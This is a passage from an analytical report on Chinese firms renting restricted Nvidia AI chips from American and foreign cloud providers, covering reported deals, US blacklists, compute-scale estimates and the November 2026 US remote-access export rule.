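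The $1 billion may include some chip rentals, since it covers cloud services as well as AI, but nobody has published a breakdown. Much of the Chinese companies' spending supports their expansion abroad. ByteDance and the fashion retailer Shein use Azure partly to comply with foreign data regulations, according to a Reuters investigation in The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*.

Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told staff in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory, according to a transcript that Bloomberg reviewed. It had risen by 400% in one financial year and roughly tripled in the next, an increase of about fifteenfold in two years. Althoff said the leading AI work was happening on America's west coast and China's east coast, and that "the one company bringing those two places together is Microsoft."

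Microsoft's public comments have been much more restrained. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, but in August 2026 it told Reuters that it remained committed to the Chinese market and faced the same regulatory environment as every other international supplier. Its president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that China accounted for about 1.5% of revenue in 2024. That would be roughly $3.7 billion, so ByteDance's spending two years later was large by comparison. It isn't clear whether Microsoft counts sales to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiaries as Chinese revenue.

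Microsoft has been shrinking inside China. It closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in five years, according to The Standard. In June 2026 it was cutting hundreds of jobs at its mainland cloud unit, according to *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026). It considered leaving the country in 2023. It stayed partly because serving the overseas operations of companies like ByteDance was profitable, three people told Reuters. Job cuts in mainland China are therefore poor evidence that Microsoft is giving up Chinese customers.

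In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mostly to use OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. The report appeared the day before the November 2026 rule took effect. At about the same time, banks paused work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). There is no evidence that ByteDance wanted the Azure deal to replace the Aolani plan.

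### What a provider knows about its customer

A cloud provider has four main sources of information about who is using a rented chip. The table compares what the provider learns when a Chinese company opens its own account and when an intermediary holds the account.

| Information | Customer's own account | Intermediary's account | How a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The customer's card or bank | The intermediary's card or bank | Pay through another company |
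| Registered company | The customer's name and address | The intermediary's name and address | Set up a shell company |
| Login location | The customer's internet address | The final user's address, if that user signs in directly | Use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country |
| Pattern of use | Type of server, region and hours | The same, possibly mixed with other users' | Split the work among several data centres or providers |

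An intermediary hides the user's identity much better than it hides the amount of computing. Even if AWS had only Yunda's name and bank details for Shenzhen University's account, it would still have known which servers the account used and for how long. Logins from a university's network could have hinted at the user's identity, unless the user had a VPN or worked through Yunda's own system. A provider can require its authorised resellers to disclose who their customers are, but this works only if the resellers are honest and the provider checks.

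Small rentals are the hardest to spot, because a dozen days on one server looks the same whether the user is a university in Shenzhen or a start-up in Berlin. A contract for thousands of chips involves negotiations, deposits and engineers on both sides, so the provider will normally know who the customer is. This is one reason Tan suggests that compliance audits start when a customer's computing use passes a threshold. Tan also notes that a customer could stay below it by splitting a training run among several clusters.

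Providers generally say they don't inspect what customers run. The US government may know more than the providers admit, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad.

Little of the reporting describes the checks the three companies make. AWS cited the law and Anthropic's licence terms in its replies to Reuters, but did not explain how it verified where a Bedrock user was. The accounts of Google's rentals mention no checks.

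Ford and Hawkins, citing unnamed people rather than the company, report that Microsoft uses automated monitoring to help stop customers from building competing products with its AI models. They also report that in China it sells models only to established companies, not to individual developers, in keeping with Chinese regulations, and that it does not monitor Chinese customers more closely than others.

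These measures are meant to protect the models, but OpenAI has complained privately that they do too little to prevent distillation. The published accounts of these complaints refer to Chinese companies in general and don't accuse ByteDance specifically. No method can completely prevent distillation, because a customer can save a model's answers and train on them later. The measures would be even less useful for rented chips, because the customer runs its own software and the provider has no answers to inspect.

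### Company filings and letters from Congress

Stock market filings can be better evidence than anonymous sources because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer, disclosed its cloud spending when it applied to list in Hong Kong. Its purchases from Alibaba Cloud grew from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. The 2025 figure equals about a third of MiniMax's research and development spending in those nine months.

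The disclosed supplier is Chinese, not American. The disclosure probably reflects Alibaba's stake in MiniMax more than the size of the purchases. Alibaba indirectly held 13.66% of MiniMax, and Hong Kong's listing rules require companies to disclose continuing deals with large shareholders. An American provider that owned no shares could have sold MiniMax just as much without being named. Alibaba also has data centres outside China, so the figure doesn't show where the chips were.

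In July 2025, three Republican members of the House wrote to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to ask whether their undersea cable systems contained parts made or maintained by Chinese or Russian companies, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Lawmakers Grill Tech Giants Over Chinese and Russian Links* (2025). The letter is sometimes relevant to arguments about the companies' ties to China, but it is not evidence that any of them rented out a restricted chip.

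### Do rentals keep Chinese customers on American technology?

The commercial case for serving Chinese customers is that they will otherwise build on someone else's technology. According to Tan, Nvidia argues that wide access to American computing ties foreign developers to American products. This argument also helps the cloud companies, but their reported replies to journalists have mostly been about obeying the law.

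The argument has a technical basis for rented chips, because developers usually write AI programs with Nvidia's software tools, and moving those programs to a Chinese chip takes time and money. The argument is weaker for finished models, which are most of what Microsoft is known to sell to Chinese companies. A customer can often switch from GPT to another model with small changes to its software. Reuters noted that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi were increasingly competitive and far cheaper.

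Critics disagree. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. On this view, a Chinese developer's loyalty to Nvidia matters little if the developer uses the rented chips to catch up with American AI companies and take their customers.

Defenders of the rentals also warn that strict customer checks would raise costs and push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Tan takes this long-term risk seriously but points out that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. The same shortage may explain some of the demand for American clouds. Zhejiang Lab wrote in its tender that it was turning to AWS because Alibaba lacked computing power, which suggests that the lab needed capacity rather than American technology in particular.

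Defenders of the rentals had also predicted that restrictions would push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and the changes to Tencent's, Alibaba's and ByteDance's 2027 budgets fit that prediction. But the speed of the change suggests that years of using Nvidia chips had not made these companies very dependent on them.

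## Who were the customers, and how much computing power did they rent?

Reported deals range from about $12,000, spent by a vocational college in Fujian, to $7 billion, which Tencent was going to pay Oracle before Oracle cancelled. Most of the named customers are universities and state institutes, but private technology groups account for almost all of the computing power. Several customers were on US government blacklists at the time, though this did not generally stop American cloud providers from serving them.

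### Universities, state companies and private groups

Nine of the eleven buyers in the 2024 tenders were universities, colleges or state research bodies. Their purchases were small, except that an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) wanted to rent 4,000 A100s.

State-owned companies appear less often, and there is no good evidence that any of them rented a restricted chip from an American provider. The carmaker Changan wanted access to OpenAI's models. China Telecom asked for H100s, but nobody has reported that it got them. iFlytek, which is partly state-owned, rented A100s, but probably from a Chinese supplier.

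The private groups that matter most are ByteDance and Tencent. SenseTime also belongs here, although it reportedly bought components rather than renting chips.

The table shows each customer's status on three US lists at the time of its deal, or when journalists first reported the deal. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List and the Unverified List, and the Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies.

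| Customer | Type | Reported dealing | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Partly state-owned company | Renting A100s, March 2023 | Entity List since October 2019 |
| SenseTime | Private company | Buying components, March 2023 | Entity List since October 2019 |
| USTC's Suzhou institute | State institute | Tender for 4,000 A100s, March 2024 | Not yet listed; USTC joined the Entity List in May 2024 |
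| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | University | Rented eight A100s, April 2024 | A different department was on the Unverified List |
| China Telecom | State-owned company | Sought H100s, June 2024 | Pentagon list |
| ByteDance | Private company | Renting from Oracle, June 2024 onwards | On none of the three lists |
| Tencent | Private company | Leased 100,000 chips from Oracle, 2026 | Pentagon list since January 2025 |
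| Northwestern Polytechnical University | University | Rented H200s and other chips from Chinese suppliers, 2026 | Entity List |

Reuters mentioned a US listing for only two of its eleven buyers, USTC and SUSTech. That doesn't prove the other nine were unlisted.

### What does each list forbid?

The Entity List is the strictest of the three for anyone selling goods. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 organisations, including iFlytek and SenseTime. Exporters then needed a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover (Mondaq, 2019). But since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send restricted chips to any buyer in China, so the listing did little to further restrict the chips in these cases.

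It could still complicate a rental slightly, because under BIS's 2009 letter, software and unpublished manuals that a provider sends to a customer can count as exports. Most such material needs no licence when it goes to an ordinary Chinese customer. An American provider could have rented iFlytek a server but would probably have needed a licence to send iFlytek an unpublished manual for it.

The institute asked for the chips in March 2024 and chose a supplier in April. The Commerce Department listed USTC in May, too late to affect the tender. According to Reuters, it listed the university for acquiring American quantum computing technology that could help China's military, and for involvement in the country's nuclear programme. The listing did not require the supplier to end a rental that had already begun.

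SUSTech's mechanical and energy engineering department had been on the Unverified List since February 2022, but the listing didn't cover the computer science department, which rented the A100s. BIS puts organisations on this list when it has been unable to check how they use American goods. Companies may still trade with them after taking extra compliance steps.

**The Pentagon's list**, by contrast, restricts the Pentagon's purchases rather than American companies' sales. Designation imposes no formal sanctions, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026). Verdict reported that the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with listed companies since June 2026, and that from 2027 it will not be able to buy goods or services that involve them. Neither ban covers American companies' sales to Tencent, so Oracle could have rented Tencent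 the chips and kept its Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon gives very brief reasons for listing companies. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), its only stated reason for listing Tencent is that the company is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese armed forces. It lists China Telecom because of its state ownership, and the entry also covers the company's cloud subsidiary, Tianyi Cloud. Changan's American research centre appears as a subsidiary of a listed weapons group. ByteDance and iFlytek are not on the list, though iFlytek is on the stricter Commerce list.

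Treasury has a separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which grew out of an older law (DLA Piper, 2026). The list stops Americans from investing in the named companies' securities, but it doesn't stop them from selling those companies computing time either.

A company's status can also change quickly. The Pentagon announced an update to its 1260H list in February 2026, withdrew it, and published a nearly identical version in June. The June list added 65 entities and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Alibaba was among those added, so it was not on the list in 2024, when it reportedly talked to Nvidia about chips for American data centres.

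Before November 2026, the restriction that came closest to covering these rentals did not depend on any list. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (May 2025) warned that an American company might need a licence to help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China. This applied only if the American company knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the export rules, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS added that companies could not "self-blind" to avoid finding out.

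Oracle could therefore have rented chips to Tencent for training a commercial chatbot. The Pentagon's phrase about the PLA might have justified asking more questions, but it was not evidence that a particular model had a military use. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they had broken no rule. The warning applied to cloud providers outside the United States.

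### How big were the rentals?

The customers rented different generations of chip, so the numbers need a common unit. An H100-equivalent restates a quantity of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak computing speed. The conversion multiplies the number of chips by the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and divides by the H100's. For USTC's request:

4,000 A100s × 4,992 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,260 H100-equivalents

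A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The newer GB300 is harder to convert because Nvidia uses the name for a unit containing two GPUs, while journalists often use it for a single GPU. Each GPU in that unit is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s for 16-bit calculations.

| Customer and provider | Money | Chips | Duration | H100-equivalents | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, AWS | $11,900 | Access to A100s, number unknown | Not given | Unknown, possibly none | Contracted; AWS denies that the college used restricted chips |
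| SUSTech, provider unknown | $27,400 | 8 A100s | 4 months | 2.5 | Contracted |
| Shenzhen University, AWS | $28,000 | A100s and H100s, number unknown | Not given | 8 for twelve days, at list price | Paid for |
| Tsinghua University, provider unknown | About $70,000 | At least 80 A100s | Not given | At least 25 | Contracted |
| USTC's Suzhou institute, provider unknown | Not given | 4,000 A100s | Not given | 1,260 | Contracted |
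| ByteDance, Oracle | $0.6–2.9 billion a year (estimate for 2025) | Unknown | Since 2022 or earlier | Unknown | In use |
| Tencent, Oracle | $7 billion | 100,000, model unknown | 5 years | 100,000 if H100s; 230,000 if B200s | Reportedly signed, then cancelled |
| ByteDance, Nscale in Norway | $24 million in 2025 | 2,304 B200s | Not given | 5,250 | In use, judging by Nscale's revenue |
| Tencent, Nscale in Indonesia | Not given | 6,000 GB300s | Not given | 15,000 or 30,000 | Planned |
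| ByteDance, Aolani in Malaysia | Over $2.5 billion for the hardware; rent unknown | 36,000 B200s | Not given | 82,000 | Planned |

H100-equivalents measure how much computing a customer could do at any moment, so the total also depends on how long the rental lasted. Shenzhen University spent enough to rent more than three times as many H100-equivalents as SUSTech had, but only for twelve days. Over four months, SUSTech got the equivalent of about 7,400 hours on one H100, compared with 2,280 for Shenzhen University.

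Tencent's lease would have provided nearly two million times as many chip-hours as Shenzhen University could have bought, for 250,000 times the money. Tencent's price per chip-hour was about an eighth of what AWS listed for an H100 at the time the university paid.

Another way to compare the rentals is to ask how long each would take to train a model that needs 10^25 operations, at 40% of peak speed:

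- USTC's 4,000 A100s would need about seven and a half months.
- ByteDance's chips in Norway would need about eight weeks.
- Aolani's planned chips would need three and a half days.
- Tencent's 100,000 chips would need about three days if they were H100s.

These times are optimistic for the largest rentals because they are based on peak speed, which doesn't account for a chip's memory or its links to other chips. Tencent's chips were also in several data centres, which makes it harder to use them all for one model. SUSTech's single server would have taken about 300 years, but most of the university rentals were for other work, such as adapting an existing model or running small experiments.

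### Why the figures should not be added together

The billion-dollar deals add up to about $12.5 billion, which is not a reliable measure of what Chinese companies spent on renting computing power. Oracle cancelled Tencent's $7 billion lease. Aolani's $2.5 billion is the price of its servers, not what ByteDance would pay to use them. The remaining $3 billion or so is the total of Nscale's reported agreements with Chinese companies, which are at different stages.

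Some money would also be counted twice. ByteDance's 2025 payments to Oracle, Aolani and Nscale might all have come from the $7 billion it reportedly budgeted for Nvidia chips outside China.

Adding up the chips in separate contracts can also count the same chip twice. A provider can rent an H100 to one customer in 2024 and another in 2026, or an intermediary can rent it from one company and sublet it to another.

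The table also contains very little evidence that the customers used the computing power. ByteDance's payments to Oracle and Nscale suggest that it was using their chips, but the evidence on the universities shows only an award or a payment.

### Aolani, Nscale and Megaspeed

Chinese companies could also rent from providers outside the United States. Aolani Cloud has been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Founded in late 2023, Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and investors including the Singapore firm K3 Ventures, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

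The Wall Street Journal reported that the two companies planned a far bigger installation of 500 Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs each, or 36,000 B200s in total. Aolani then had only about $100 million worth of hardware, so the plan would have expanded the company about 25-fold. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, it was unclear who was paying for this, although the first payments had reportedly been made. Banks later paused work on a loan for the chips.

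Aolani said it follows all export controls and that its customers do not own the chips. Shipments of Nvidia chips to Malaysia did not usually need a US licence at the time. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia's compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner receives any hardware. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s at a data centre in Indonesia.

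The British company Nscale is a better-documented case because it filed papers with US regulators to list its shares in New York. One of them, a $105 million loan agreement, finances 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord in Norway and names a cloud contract with Spring, a Singapore company. The Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that it brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 revenue, about $24 million out of $33 million. Neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*.

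The number of chips comes from a legal document, while the customer's identity depends on a newspaper's reporting. Few other cases have a chip count this reliable. The loan's disclosure also helps explain why Nscale seems so prominent, because a private company with no plans to sell shares would not have published it.

Nscale's Chinese business has since grown. The Financial Times put its leasing deals with Chinese companies at about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). ByteDance's leases are in Norway and Iceland, and Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Nscale also talked to Alibaba but apparently did not reach a final deal. Tencent's plan would replace 7% to 30% of the computing power the company lost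 when Oracle cancelled, depending on which chips Oracle was going to provide and how the Financial Times counted the GB300s.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, may have been larger than either. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). TechSpot doesn't name the customers or say how many chips they used. The Justice Department reportedly suspected Megaspeed of diverting some of its chips to China, and customers could not have rented any diverted chips abroad.

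The US government could still restrict these companies when they used a non-American provider, because the chips were American. In 2024 it pushed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. G42 agreed because it needed Nvidia's chips and wanted the $1.5 billion that Microsoft was offering to invest, according to The Decoder.

### How much came from American providers?

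Nobody appears to have published the American share of the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rough calculation shows that it could fall anywhere in a wide range.

The main unknown on the American side is the size of ByteDance's business with Oracle. If ByteDance paid the same $1.60 per chip-hour as Tencent, its estimated 2025 spending would have rented 40,000 to 200,000 H100s for the whole year. A higher price would mean fewer chips. Some of the chips ByteDance rented were in Virginia rather than abroad.

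The estimate for non-American providers depends mostly on Megaspeed. ByteDance's chips in Norway are equivalent to 5,250 H100s, and Aolani's existing $100 million of hardware is probably about 3,000 H100s. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips. At about $69,000 per B200, the price of Aolani's planned systems, that much money would buy about 70,000 B200s, equivalent to 160,000 H100s.

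If Megaspeed rented all of this to Chinese customers and ByteDance's Oracle business was at the low end, American providers supplied about a fifth of the total. Their share rises to more than nine tenths if Megaspeed rented out very little and the Oracle business was at the high end. The calculation leaves out every provider whose capacity nobody has reported, including Microsoft and Google.

Chinese customers seem to be moving toward non-American providers, though it is a little less clear what share of their computing power they rent from American ones. With Tencent's Oracle lease cancelled, the large new rentals that journalists described by chip count in 2026 were all with non-American providers. ByteDance's reported 2025 budget also suggests this, because Oracle could have received at most about half of it.

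Chinese companies were also getting permission to buy chips. In January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the approved chips had nearly five times the capacity of Aolani's planned installation. The approval doesn't show that the chips were delivered. The B200 and other chips in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation remained off limits, so renting abroad was still the main legal way to use them.

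### What did the customers do with the chips?

The purpose of most of the university rentals is unknown. Reuters found no stated project in the tenders from Shenzhen University, SUSTech, Tsinghua or USTC's institute. The missing information matters most for USTC, because its tender was the largest and the US added the university to the Entity List within two months. The reporting does not connect the 4,000 A100s to the quantum or nuclear work that led to the listing.

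Northwestern Polytechnical University's contracts with Chinese suppliers were for adapting AI models and for simulating structures and fluid flow. Such simulations are useful in designing civilian and military aircraft.

ByteDance wanted Aolani's chips for AI research outside China and to serve customers of its international apps, according to The Decoder. It earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so it has good reason to want computers outside China.

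### Whose chips trained Kimi K3?

The strongest public claim about what a Chinese company did with chips abroad concerns Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The following week Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that he wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios.

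Kratsios grouped together buying GB300s and renting them, which had different legal positions. A seller needed a licence to supply GB300s to Moonshot anywhere outside the United States, because Moonshot is headquartered in China. Renting time on GB300s that someone else owned in Thailand was generally legal in July 2026. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also described the government's claim as covering both purchased systems and time on foreign clouds.

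It is unclear how much of K3's training took place on either set of chips. Kratsios wrote only that training was "likely", and the published accounts do not include the number of chips or hours. Stanciuc described the party in Thailand as unnamed. There is no evidence that it was an American cloud provider, so K3 does not belong with the AWS and Oracle cases.

After Kratsios made his accusation, the government was still investigating whether Moonshot had trained K3 on restricted GB300s outside China, according to Li (2026) in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began a wider review, according to Stanciuc's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. They were compiling one list of countries where black markets moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department.

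He also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some credited K3's own technical innovations. Their objection doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on rented GB300s, since it could have done so with or without Fable's answers.

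## Which of these rentals does the US rule of November 2026 cover?

The rule covers the large offshore rentals, such as Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent, but not the small university accounts. It almost certainly does not cover chips that stay in the United States, such as those ByteDance has rented from Oracle in Virginia. A covered rental is allowed if the supplier gets a licence, and BIS decides each application individually.

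### How the rule came about

Offshore rentals became a political problem in the summer of 2026, when the White House made its accusation against Moonshot AI. By August, BIS enforcement staff were reviewing where Chinese companies used restricted chips remotely. Chinese companies were also paying for computing far in advance, as Tencent's accounts showed.

The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process in reporting, shortly before the release, that the department was completing the rule. When the rule came out on 16 November, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. TechSpot explained that BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and then asks other departments for comments.

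Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that this announcement showed Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". That is a lot to infer from a press release, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was blocking measures on Megaspeed and chip exports that his department and others had wanted for months. There was clearly a dispute, though it isn't clear what Commerce objected to.

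BIS published the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

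### What needs a licence?

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, numbered 744.24. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains it, a supplier needs a licence when four conditions hold:

- The supplier exports a restricted chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
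- The chip is for a data centre that will give computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. (The test also covers Macau and the other countries under US arms embargo.)
- That computing power is "significant", which means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.
- The supplier knows about this use.

The earlier example of a Singapore subsidiary renting 1,000 H100s in Johor meets all four conditions. The American provider ships the servers to Malaysia, the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, and the chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. If the provider has already agreed to the rental when it ships the servers, it also knows who will use them.

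Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, as elsewhere in the export rules. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so a provider could not safely rely only on the Singapore address on the contract.

According to Morrison Foerster, the test applies to what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. If Nvidia sells chips to a Norwegian data centre that unexpectedly finds a Chinese customer two years later, Nvidia's original sale doesn't become a violation. But the data centre needs a licence before it gives that customer more than the threshold amount. The duty to get a licence falls on whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, even if they had no part in the original export.

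BIS can regulate a rental without treating the rental itself as an export because it regulates a change in the use of a chip that is already abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

Providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, counting from 19 November. A provider that misses it will "face future export restrictions", so the explicit threat is to its supply of new chips.

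Foreign-made products are normally exempt from US export rules if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value. But suppliers of servers assembled abroad can't use that exemption if they know about the prohibited use.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance could benefit more than any other reported customer. Oracle could keep hosting TikTok's recommendation system in its Malaysian data centres without a licence, but would need one if ByteDance used the same chips to train a large language model.

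That distinction will be hard to enforce. An engineer can switch a server from one job to the other in minutes, so Oracle would probably have to rely on ByteDance's assurances or start monitoring its work.

### The separate rule for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

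Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exclusion does not affect section 744.24. Oracle can therefore send H100s to Johor for a Japanese carmaker without a licence, but needs one to send them for ByteDance if the rental is above the threshold and goes beyond recommendations.

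Aolani, ByteDance's non-American supplier in Malaysia, needs a licence for new chips in either case. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in South-East Asia, except in serving large Chinese customers.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide before it needs a licence. The table gives the smallest number of chips whose combined TPP exceeds the threshold.

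| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 |

Running at 40% of peak speed, any of these groups of chips would need a little over a year to train a model that takes 10^25 operations. A company could therefore do substantial research, and adapt or run existing models, while staying under the threshold, but a company trying to keep up with the leading developers would soon exceed it. Renting 760 H100s at the $1.60 per chip-hour that Tencent was going to pay would cost about $10.7 million a year.

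TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a rental lasts. A company could use 750 H100s for five years and stay below it. At AWS's list price, Shenzhen University's $28,000 would have paid for 95 eight-GPU H100 servers for three hours, briefly putting the university above the threshold.

### Which of the reported rentals would exceed it?

The next table applies the threshold to the reported cases as if the rule had been in force at the time. "Yes" assumes the customer used the chips for something other than recommendations.

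| Rental | Location | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University from AWS | Unknown | 126,000 for one H100 server | 0.01 | No, on its own |
| Tsinghua University, 80 A100s | Unknown, probably China | 400,000 | 0.03 | No, on its own |
| USTC's Suzhou institute, 4,000 A100s | Unknown, probably China | 20 million | 1.7 | Above the threshold |
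| Tencent from Oracle, 100,000 chips | South-East Asia | 0.5 to 3.6 billion | 42 to 300 | Yes |
| ByteDance from Oracle | Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | Almost certainly |
| ByteDance from Oracle | Virginia | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| ByteDance from Nscale, 2,304 B200s | Norway | 83 million | 7 | Yes |
| ByteDance from Aolani, 36,000 B200s | Malaysia | 1.3 billion | 108 | Yes |
| Tencent from Nscale, 6,000 GB300s | Indonesia | 240 or 470 million | 20 or 40 | Yes |

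Nobody has reported the GPU model in Tencent's Oracle lease, so its range runs from A100s to B200s. Even if the chips were A100s, Oracle would have had to spread them over at least 42 unconnected data centres to stay below the threshold, and the reported number is only "several".

The number of chips ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia is unknown. But if its 2025 spending bought 40,000 to 200,000 H100s worldwide, less than 2% of the lower number would be enough to exceed the threshold.

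The rule probably makes little difference to the USTC institute. If its supplier kept the 4,000 A100s in Hefei, anyone shipping additional restricted chips there already needed a licence. For the same reason, the rule changes little for AI-Galaxy and the other Chinese companies that rented out chips inside China.

Whether the rule covers the Fujian college's rental may depend on what "access" means. The college's tender offered access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, which would exceed the threshold, but the college could afford the whole cluster for only 44 minutes. If "access" meant everything an account holder could in theory rent, almost any cloud account would count. It makes more sense to count the chips the provider actually makes available to the customer.

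Sales of finished AI models are harder to classify. ByteDance mostly pays Microsoft for answers from OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs on its own chips in places such as Singapore. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cites both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule. On a broad reading, Microsoft is providing computing power for ByteDance. But ByteDance can't choose the chips or run its own software on them, so it is buying a service rather than access to a chip.

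### Are chips in the United States covered?

The rule almost certainly does not cover rentals of GPUs in US data centres. Section 744.24 applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Moving a server from a factory in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, and neither is importing one into the US from Taiwan. BIS also describes the new restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers".

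The same document mentions data centres "wherever located", which describes where an exported chip is going. This extends the rule well beyond South-East Asia, for example to ByteDance's chips in Norway. The requirement still applies only when there is an export or foreign transfer, so the phrase does not bring in chips that stay in Virginia.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Oracle linked a site in Virginia to one in Johor and rented a Chinese company 500 H100s in each, the total would be 15.8 million TPP. Oracle might then need a licence for the chips in Johor, even though the chips at each site would be below the threshold on their own.

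The rule could therefore move some Chinese rentals to the United States. A Chinese company that can't rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent them in Virginia, if it were willing to work where American intelligence agencies can more easily collect information.

Closing this gap would probably take an act of Congress, such as the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill covers foreigners' remote access to items subject to the export regulations. Those items include chips in the United States.

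### Can customers stay below the threshold by splitting a rental?

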